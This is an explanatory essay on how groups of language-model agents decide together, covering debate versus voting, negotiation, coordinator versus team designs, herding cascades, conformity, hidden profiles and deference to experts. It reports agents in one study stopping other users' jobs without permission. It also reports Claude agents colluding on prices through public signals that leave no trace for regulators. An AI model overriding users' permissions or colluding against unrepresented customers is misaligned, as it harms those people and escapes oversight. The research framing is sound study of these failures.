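In this model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on "release" and 2 on "bank" blames the release with probability 60%. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents that gave that answer, including itself. If four out of five agents blame the release, this agent's weights become 7 and 3, and its probability of blaming the release rises to 70%. If only two do, its weights become 5 and 5, and the probability falls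 to 50%.

Let *p* be the agent's probability of giving the right answer and *A* the sum of its weights. It reads *n* answers, written by agents whose average probability of being right is *q*. It can expect *nq* of those answers to be right, so its expected new probability is

(*Ap* + *nq*) / (*A* + *n*).

When *q* = *p*, this equals *p*. The agent may end the round more or less confident in the truth, but on average its confidence does not change. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

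Voting still helps in this model, as in Condorcet's theorem, but it helps less after a debate. Suppose the release is to blame and all five agents start with weights of 3 and 2. A vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote is right only 66.7% of the time. All five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

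One of the theorem's two assumptions is that *q* = *p*, which holds for copies of a model with the same evidence. But an agent that reads answers from better-informed agents should improve. For groups of unequal agents, Choi and colleagues prove instead that a measure of the group's collective belief stays constant on average.

The other assumption, that agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, is more serious. A diagnosis backed by a fault notice from the bank adds 1, the same as a guess. If agents gave more weight to well-supported answers, their beliefs would tend to move towards the truth and discussion would help. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents respond to numbers alone, not that good arguments are useless. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do respond to numbers alone.

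Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads every answer | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every agent reads every answer | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads only some answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
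| Two rounds, one central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without debate had the highest average score for both models. For Qwen, however, its lead over two rounds of full debate came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

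The arithmetic result also fits the theorem poorly. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but after three rounds of debate the group's vote was right only 67% of the time. If discussion had left the agents' average accuracy unchanged, the final vote would be unlikely to fall that far below a single agent's accuracy. Agents seem to have abandoned correct answers during the debate. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round, which fits the theorem as a general tendency, but this pattern evidently doesn't hold equally well on every task.

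Choi and colleagues also ran two of the tests with the larger Qwen2.5 32B. Voting beat the best form of debate by 0.3 points on school mathematics and tied with it on the other test. They also gave the 7B agents different professional roles. On medical questions, a team with roles such as doctor and psychologist did better with debate, scoring 84.2% after two rounds compared with 82.4% with a vote alone. On school mathematics, a team with roles such as mathematician and lawyer did worse with debate, scoring 80.3% compared with 93.7% with a vote.

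Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When they froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy rose to about 83%, but this requires already knowing the right answer. The practical versions relied on the majority's answer instead, for example by letting agents keep an answer that matched it. With Qwen, two rounds of debate then reached about 76% accuracy, which is better than ordinary debate but no better than voting at the start.

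### When consensus helps

Nguyen and colleagues' results are more favourable to discussion. They gave three agents 264 yes-or-no questions about the Japanese Civil Code, each with the relevant articles. The agents either debated to consensus or discussed each question for a fixed number of rounds and then voted.

| Model | Best single-agent method | Consensus | Discussion, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
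| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus worked better than voting with the two larger models but worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models can criticise each other constructively, while smaller ones give in too easily and need voting to keep their answers independent.

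Four models are limited evidence for a general claim about model size, and size is a poor guide to ability here. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and with a plain prompt it scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B. If ability determined which decision rule works best, the same rule should have worked best for both models. Some of the gaps are also small, such as the two-point gap between voting and consensus for Qwen3-8B, which amounts to about half a dozen questions.

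Not every model gains from working in a team. With Qwen3-32B, the best single-agent method beat both team methods, and Llama 3.1 8B lost more than four points even under the better rule. In Kaesberg's thesis, smaller models gained more from discussion than larger ones, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's result. The task may explain the difference, since an agent that misreads a legal exception can give the others a plausible reason to misread it too.

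The successful debates that Nguyen and colleagues print contain little debate. In one, the answer depended on an exception at the end of an article. A single agent missed it in all three attempts, but the first agent in the team noticed it immediately and the other two agreed. In another, the first agent combined two articles that had to be read together, again before anyone had replied. These successes may owe more to the expert roles or to a lucky first attempt than to discussion. The experiment's only test of voting without discussion used repeated runs of one model, on a setting that kept its answers very similar. It therefore doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues' claim that voting provides most of the gain.

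One of the failures did result from discussion. All three agents correctly answered that the holder of a pledge on land pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the second round, one of them objected that the article doesn't mention contracts, and all three switched to the wrong answer. Accuracy generally fell as Nguyen and colleagues added rounds, and they recommend stopping as soon as the agents agree, which would have kept the right answer in this case.

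A split vote can be a sign that a team's answer is less reliable. In some teams of weaker models, unanimous decisions were right about 70% of the time, while split decisions, which occurred on about a quarter of the questions, were right 48% of the time. A company could send split decisions to a person. Consensus rules remove this sign because they keep the agents talking until they agree.

For a factual question such as the cause of the payment failure, I would have the agents answer separately and vote, then discuss the question only if the vote is split. The discussion should be about the evidence, such as whether the bank's fault notice covers the minutes when payments failed. The next section explains how groups come to abandon good evidence during discussion.

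### When the agents want different things

So far, all the agents have had the same principal and the same goal, so more evidence could in theory settle any disagreement. Evidence may not be enough when agents represent people with different interests. Suppose the payments team and the refunds team each have an agent, and the new release contains a fix that the refunds team badly needs. Both agents may accept that the release is leaking connections and still disagree about withdrawing it. They need to negotiate, because a vote would only let the side with more agents win.

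The table gives invented values for what each outcome is worth to each team:

| Outcome | Payments team | Refunds team |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the whole release now | 10 | 0 |
| Spend 20 minutes separating out the refund fix, then withdraw the rest | 7 | 6 |
| Leave the release running | 0 | 8 |
| No agreement, so a manager picks the first or third option by coin toss | 5 | 4 |

An offer is a proposal to settle on one of the outcomes. The payments agent might open by proposing immediate withdrawal, and the refunds agent by proposing to leave the release alone. A concession is a move to an offer that is worse for the agent making it and better for the other side. The last row shows the fallback, which is what each team can expect if the talks fail. Neither agent should accept an outcome worse than its fallback. This rules out both opening offers, since only the compromise is better than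 the fallback for both teams.

Negotiations can fail when an agent overvalues its fallback. If the payments agent wrongly believes that the manager will always take its side, it values the fallback at 10 and turns down a compromise worth 7. If it hides its real values to get a better deal, the refunds agent may not realise that the compromise is possible. Every minute of talking also does harm, because payments are still failing.

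Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish two ways agents acting for different people can fail. In a failure of control, an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. For example, the refunds agent might accept immediate withdrawal to be agreeable. In a failure of cooperation, the agents serve their principals but work badly together. For example, both might insist on their opening offers and end up with the coin toss. Either failure can come from mismatched preferences or a lack of competence.

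### Separate agents compared with one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how well current models handle such situations. They built 77 scenarios in four environments. In each, several simulated users wanted things that could not all be done in full, though reasonable compromises existed:

- In the API key environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of tokens for overnight jobs. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million.
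- In the merge queue, four users each want a bug fix added to a shared program before a deadline, but the machines that test the fixes can't get through all of them in time.
- In the clinic, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. Seeing one of them means moving a routine appointment and finding that patient another time.
- In the personal assistant environment, 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking. One of them has a particular request, such as having only a side dish or eating early because of medication.

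Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served every user (a coordinator) with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. They also tested silent teams, whose agents could not message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome for the group.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
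|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant environment, the coordinator fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as the team. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, which were used in some of the environments, also tended to do worse as teams.

A coordinator reads every request in one context and has no reason to favour one user over another. But all the users must trust it with their information, which competitors or strangers may refuse to do. The scores measure the outcome for the group, so a team with a low score could still have served one of its users very well.

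**Budget.** In larger teams, many agents never acted at all. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did something, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Ending a low-value job may benefit the group as a whole, but the job's owner did not agree to it.

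Being able to send messages did not reliably help teams in the clinic setting. With four of the five models, silent teams did as well as talking teams or better. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for talking teams on the same runs. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed. Many failures occurred because agents avoided moving routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. Opus 5 often booked the urgent patients for a later day, and Sonnet 5 often offered them a waiting list or advice. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5 missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

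**Group orders.** The messages were usually sent but often not read in time. The agent that placed the order had been sent the particular request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had it in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it did not. Agents also undid each other's changes, and in at least 65% of runs with each model, some agent made an edit that went against the request. Paliskara and colleagues used Opus 5 as the judge, and it found that an agent had made an unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude runs. They did not check its verdicts against human judgements, and for the Opus 5 teams it was judging copies of itself.

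Most of these failures happened because the agents failed to act, failed to rank the users' needs or went ahead before reading what the others had written, not because they exchanged offers and found no compromise that suited everyone. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this is largely a lack of competence at cooperation.

That may be why fairly simple fixes worked, though each environment needed a different one:

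| Environment | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A team leader told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merge queue | A leader, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last fix | 97% for both Claude models, above the coordinator |
| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and book before ending the call | 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator |
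| Personal assistant | A block on ordering until the agent has read its messages | Rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs |

The merge queue didn't really need a leader, because Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without one. In the personal assistant environment, letting only a leader place the order rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, about the same as the 46% rescued by simply running them again. The block on placing the order worked because it dealt with the problem of unread messages.

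The fixed teams' lead over the coordinator is less impressive than it looks because the winning clinic teams had extra instructions that addressed their known mistakes, and the coordinator did not. The coordinator might have improved as much with the same help. The fixes also require someone who can appoint a leader or set priorities. The two teams arguing about the payment release have a manager who can do that, but two companies whose agents meet in a market usually don't.

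### Agreements that harm outsiders

A negotiation that satisfies every agent can still have a bad result, because the agents may reach a deal at the expense of someone who isn't represented. The standard example is price fixing, where two sellers both gain by keeping their prices high and their customers pay more.

Anthropic found collusion of this kind in its August 2026 experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the study, the agents coordinated prices through public signals without communicating directly, so cutting off private messages didn't restore competition.

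Agents that see each other's prices can keep them high without ever communicating. Suppose two companies process card payments at a cost of €1 each and compete for 100 customers, who all choose the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge €3, each earns €100 a round. An agent that cuts its price to €2.90 wins every customer and earns €190 that round. If its rival then starts a price war that drives both prices down to €1.10, each earns €5 a round from then on. After two rounds, the agent that cut its price has earned €195, compared with €200 if it had left the price alone, and it falls further behind every round. An agent that expects its rival to retaliate in this way therefore has a good reason to keep its price high.

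Earlier experiments support this explanation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, partly because of concern about price wars. They found similar behaviour in auctions. Harmless-looking phrases in the agents' instructions also had a large effect on prices, so a company could raise its prices this way without meaning to collude.

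This makes it difficult for a regulator to step in. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, points out in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that without evidence of a threat or an agreement, it is very hard to challenge a price just because it seems wrong. Agents that coordinate by watching each other's public prices may leave no messages for an investigator to find.

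## Herding and the loss of minority evidence

Herding occurs when an agent adopts the view of others in place of its own evidence. Agents that see each other's votes can settle on a wrong answer this way, even if each one draws a sensible conclusion from what it sees. Similarly, pricing agents that watch each other can settle on a high price without exchanging messages. Herding differs from correlated errors, which copies of a model can make without any contact.

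### How a line of careful voters goes wrong

Economists worked out the logic of herding in two independent papers in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each has had one private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first tip and her own cancel out, so she goes by the 51% and picks A too. Her choice reveals nothing about her tip, which leaves the third person in the same position, and all 100 end up at A.

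The same can happen in the payment investigation if agents vote in turn. Suppose the release and the bank are equally likely causes. Each agent has one independent piece of evidence, which points to the true cause 70% of the time. It sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. If the case for each cause is equally strong, it votes according to its own evidence.

1. The first agent votes by its own evidence. Say it blames the bank.
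2. If the second agent's evidence points to the release, the two pieces balance, so it votes for the release and the count is level again. If its evidence also points to the bank, the bank leads by two.
3. The third agent now has two pieces of evidence for the bank and at most one for the release. Each piece changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so even with evidence against the bank, its odds on the bank are (7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3, or 70%. It votes for the bank either way.
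4. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have blamed the bank whatever its evidence, so it learns nothing from that vote. It faces the same choice as the third and votes the same way, as does every later agent.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). With these numbers, the first two votes are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. They split the other 42% of the time, and the next two agents start afresh. The chance that a long line settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. After ten votes, only about 1.3% of lines (0.42⁵) have yet to enter a cascade.

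The table compares this with sealed votes, where no agent sees another's vote before casting its own.

| Agents | Majority wrong, sealed votes | Majority wrong, votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| No limit | 0% | 15.5% |

With three agents, voting in turn does not reduce accuracy, because two matching votes decide the result. With five, it lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. The loss grows with the size of the group, because a cascade wastes the evidence of everyone who joins it. If fifteen agents vote in turn and all blame the bank, the result reflects the evidence of only the first two and is right about 84% of the time. Anyone who assumed the votes were independent would think the result practically certain.

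The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on what undecided agents do. It is 15.5% if they follow their own evidence and about 24.7% if they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume. Banerjee's formal model has them follow their own evidence because this minimizes herding. Language models have no such built-in rule, so their chance of a wrong cascade may be higher than 15.5%.

### When agents share reasons as well as votes

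Agents in a swarm usually send each other explanations, which the voters in these models cannot do, and in principle this makes a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a line in which people see only earlier choices with one in which they also see the evidence behind them. Both lines behave identically until a cascade starts. After that, people in the first line add no information by joining in, while people in the second still add their evidence to the common pool, even when they vote with the crowd. A long enough run of contrary evidence then reverses the second group's choice. Cascades based on votes alone rest on so little evidence that one new public fact can also overturn them. In the payment case, a notice from the bank that its systems ran normally all afternoon could be enough.

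This protection depends on agents reporting evidence that contradicts their vote. A language model that has decided to follow the majority can easily write a fluent case for the majority's answer and omit the conflicting log line it found. The next agent then mistakes the repeated argument for a second one.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes something close to this in agents that assess applications one after another. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed with each other over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to the models' authoritative-sounding rationales, which make dissent harder to sustain. Similar models could also reach the same verdict independently, so the high agreement alone doesn't prove that the first agent's reasons swayed the rest. There is stronger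 evidence of influence in how later agents responded to hedged phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable". They read these as warnings, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data.

### What visible names and votes change

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied herding in a team of agents that share full answers, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent either proposes a new answer or votes for an existing one, without waiting for the others. A new answer during the voting cancels the votes and restarts the vote, so that every agent can consider it. Once all the agents have answered and voted, the agent whose answer won reads everything and writes the final version.

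By default, agents saw answers under neutral labels and could not see each other's votes. Tian and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, using a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Default | Authors' names visible | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 votes for its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% | – |
| GPT-5's answer wins | 29.8% | 40.9% | – |
| The vote ends in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% | – |
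| The answer with the first vote wins | 54.1% | – | 67.8% |

When names were visible, three of the four models voted for themselves more often, which caused more ties. When votes were visible, the first vote predicted the winner more often, and for GPT-5's answers the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their vote. The order of voting therefore influenced the result, even though every agent could read every answer in full. This does not show that the decisions became less accurate, because the early leader may have been the best answer.

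Hiding names and votes did not fully protect minority answers. Under the default settings, at least one agent had the right answer in 64% of the questions that the team got wrong. In one question, the agents had to work out how many of six stars a certain instrument could detect. Only Claude Sonnet 4 realised that one star was bright enough to saturate the detector, and the other three models outvoted it. The stated reason for choosing the winning answer included praise for mentioning saturation, although Tian and colleagues report that the model that wrote the answer had not considered it.

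### How often models give up a right answer

Most experiments on conformity follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people judge the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. In the version for language models, a model first answers alone, then sees answers that the researchers wrote and attributed to other agents, and answers again.

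*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 23 open-weight models on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science questions (GPQA) and factual questions without answer options (SimpleQA). The table gives the share of right answers that models dropped for their peers' wrong answer.

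| What the model sees | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, bare answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The number of wrong peers had far more effect than how they presented their answer. Increasing the number from one to four doubled the conformity rate on MMLU, while adding a brief reason raised it by about two points and expressing certainty lowered it. Since reasons for a wrong answer were even slightly persuasive, shared explanations may not reliably stop a cascade.

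Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But of the answers that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer, four peers still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Models that knew more conformed less, but size made no difference between 2.4 billion and 70 billion active parameters. Conformity was highest on questions where the model could not check the answer itself.

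Researchers disagree about whether peers do more harm than good. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models, each with six simulated peers. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided. The divided group is a skewed baseline for comparing these increases of 47 and 19 points, because three of its members gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, so it already leaned towards the truth. The rates with unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together. Results also varied widely between models. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers, while Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4%.

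Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, they corrected about 60% of their wrong answers when their peers unanimously gave the right one, and abandoned about 25% of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one. Language models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct.

A model's conformity also depends on who its peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, all giving the same wrong answer. When the peers had no label, the models gave up their own answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue", without explaining what that meant. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the peers were also labelled blue and fell to 4.2% when they were labelled green. The green label helped the models in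 this test because the peers were always wrong, but a model that discounts outsiders for their colour would presumably also ignore them when they are right. Conformity also fell, to 6.9%, when the peers came from another model family, so labels such as the model's name could have a similar effect in a company whose agents come from several suppliers.

### Cascades in large populations

Experiments with scripted peers can show that a model follows a crowd, but not how the crowd forms, because the scripted answers never respond to anything. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let the crowd form by itself. They adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

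The agents saw 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which one to recommend. Each recommendation raised a count that later agents in the same "world" could see. For each of 13 models, eight worlds of 720 agents displayed the counts, eight more also listed the songs by popularity, and one world of 1,440 agents showed no counts. Since every world began at zero, differences between them had to come from chance and from how agents reacted to earlier choices.

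Two halves of a population recommended nearly the same songs when agents saw no counts of earlier choices, but different songs became popular in parallel worlds when agents saw the counts. For all 13 models, when the songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later ranking better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. People in the original experiment also herded, but in 15 of their 16 worlds the later choices were closer to independent taste than the early ones. The language models did not consistently recover in this way.

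The comparison with people is loose, since people listened to real songs and the agents read lyrics. Recommendations also have no right answer, so the experiment measures departure from independent judgement, not error. Differences between the models are easier to interpret. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs appeared in order of popularity. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on general tests departed less from independent judgement. This fits poorly with the position paper's claim that larger models make cascades worse. However, the song counts came without arguments, while each agent in the chains of assessors wrote a rationale. Stronger models may be harder to sway with a number but also write more persuasive rationales.

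### Facts that only one agent holds

A group can also lose evidence because nobody mentions it, even when no one is outvoted. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are decisions where the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and those known to only one member favour the right one.

Suppose four agents investigate the payment failure and this time the bank is at fault. All four know that the release went out at 14:00, that failures began at 14:03 and that the release changed some database code. These shared facts point to the release. But each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that servers still running the old version are failing too, the second that every failed card comes from a single bank, the third that the same bank failed in the same way last month, and the fourth that the database is healthy. Together, these four facts show that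 the release is not the cause. If each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its own fact, all four facts are mentioned only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Human groups do badly at such tasks. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that groups discuss shared facts more often than private ones, and that members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups were significantly less likely to reach the right decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts.

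In August 2026, Anthropic gave hidden profiles to groups of four Claude agents. Each group discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the decisions themselves were easy.

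With only two options, a score of 17% to 36% is below the 50% expected from guessing. The shared facts led those groups to the wrong option, as the experimenters intended, and discussion seldom corrected the error. Sealed votes would not have helped, because each agent's partial evidence already favoured the wrong option.

Studies of this problem typically compare a group with a single agent that has all the evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) makes this comparison in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that distribute evidence across a group of language models. The comparison separates failures to share evidence from failures to reason about it. It also suggests the simple alternative of putting all the evidence in one agent's context whenever it fits.

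### A lying source, and why more scepticism is not enough

Anthropic's second test shows the danger of telling agents to take every report seriously so that they don't ignore lone voices. One agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out because the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports.

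Newer models did better. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies, one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it.

The two tests can look alike to the listening agents, because in both a single agent reports something that the others do not. If a harness tells agents to discount any claim that only one source makes, they will be less likely to believe the liar, but they will also tend to dismiss the agent that knows the old servers are failing. Telling them to believe such claims helps that agent get through but also makes them easier to deceive. Changing the general level of trust therefore reduces one kind of failure while increasing the other.

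Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off by scoring each remedy for conformity on resistance, which is how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it adopted a right answer from correct peers. The strongest published remedy, an instruction to reflect on the answer, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Their own instruction, designed to avoid any fixed leaning, told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. Across the five instructions that demanded an immediate answer, receptivity fell almost linearly as resistance rose.

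An agent can tell a liar from a lone witness by checking whether other evidence contradicts the claim. The liar's reports conflict with those of honest scouts, while the report about the old servers conflicts with no other report and can be checked by any agent with access. An agent therefore needs a way to check claims as well as a different attitude. Hussain and Nielbo's results support this. Asking models to work through the question before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in the MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. Neither changed much in subjects that depend on recall. They expect that looking the answer up or running a tool would help more widely, but they did not test this. The trade-off also doesn't hold for all models, since Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests.

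### Whether teams defer to their best member

An agent may also be in the minority because it knows more overall than the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams make use of such a member. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

In one set of tasks, Pappu and colleagues had teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea, and gave one agent the official experts' reasoning. The teams' errors were 79% larger than that agent's own errors on the Moon task and 56% larger on the sea task. Telling everyone who the expert was did not help, as the errors were then 82% and 59% larger. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The transcripts suggest that the model teams fell short because the other agents proposed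 a position halfway between the expert's ranking and their own instead of adopting the expert's. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon task. The gap between team and expert also widened as the team grew from two agents to eight.

Averaging does make a team more resistant to sabotage. When one member was instructed to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely suffered because the other members diluted its influence, just as they can dilute the influence of a member who alone has the right evidence.

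Agents can compromise on a ranking, but a company must either withdraw a release or keep it. Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of stronger models on ordinary test questions, which leave no room for compromise either. The fourth column gives the score when the team had been told which member was best on each question. The last column gives the score the team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever at least one member had one.

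| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who is best | Perfect choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams fall 6% to 41% short of their experts. For these tests, the shortfall is relative to the last column, a standard that no single model meets. The teams were one or two points behind the best single model on four tests and about ten points behind it on MATH-500.

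Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams struggle mainly with using their expert rather than identifying it. This holds for the Moon and sea tasks. But on GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to a perfect choice, so much of the problem there was that the team didn't know whom to follow. These differences are rough because each test had only 100 questions. No real company has a label showing who is best on each question.

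### Remedies and their costs

Sealed first answers stop cascades directly, which is why Soffer and colleagues recommend them. In the table of votes, they reduce the error rate with fifteen agents from about 15.5% to 5%. Like any separate analysis, they take extra time and money. A partial seal also helps. Banerjee points out that a group might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. If the first five agents vote sealed and the rest then vote in turn, a long line ends up wrong about 10% of the time. But sealed answers do not bring out private facts, and they protect only the first round.

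Hiding the tally extends the protection to later rounds. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tally reduced the first vote's success rate from 67.8% to 54.1%, and hiding the authors' names reduced ties. Little evidence is lost, because the agents can still read each other's arguments. But they take longer to converge, which matters while payments are failing, and they can no longer use the vote count as a guide when the majority is right.

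To recover private facts, the orchestrator can ask each agent for what only it knows before anyone gives an opinion. The orchestrator chose each agent's context, so it can often tell which files only one agent has read. The nearest test is another task from Pappu and colleagues, a hidden profile in which each agent held private facts about one of four election candidates. When the team knew who was the expert on whom, its excess error over the expert baseline fell from 66% to 17%. Both figures are uncertain by about 17 points, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The request adds one message per agent and lengthens the context. An agent may also lie or be mistaken in its answer, so someone should check a decisive fact at its source, for example by looking at the error rate on the old servers.

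The evidence for assigning a dissenter is weaker. Hussain and Nielbo tested a devil's advocate that disagrees with the majority by giving a different wrong answer. It had no clear effect on resistance, which fell in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU, and it lowered receptivity by 3.7 points. A correct dissenter lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA, but a system's designer can't assign an agent to be correct. Even a correct dissenter may not be enough. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct dissenter from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference, and one from the other group made models follow their own group's wrong majority more often (21.4%, compared with 16.7% without a dissenter). A dissenter is probably more useful when told to look for evidence against the leading answer than when told to disagree.

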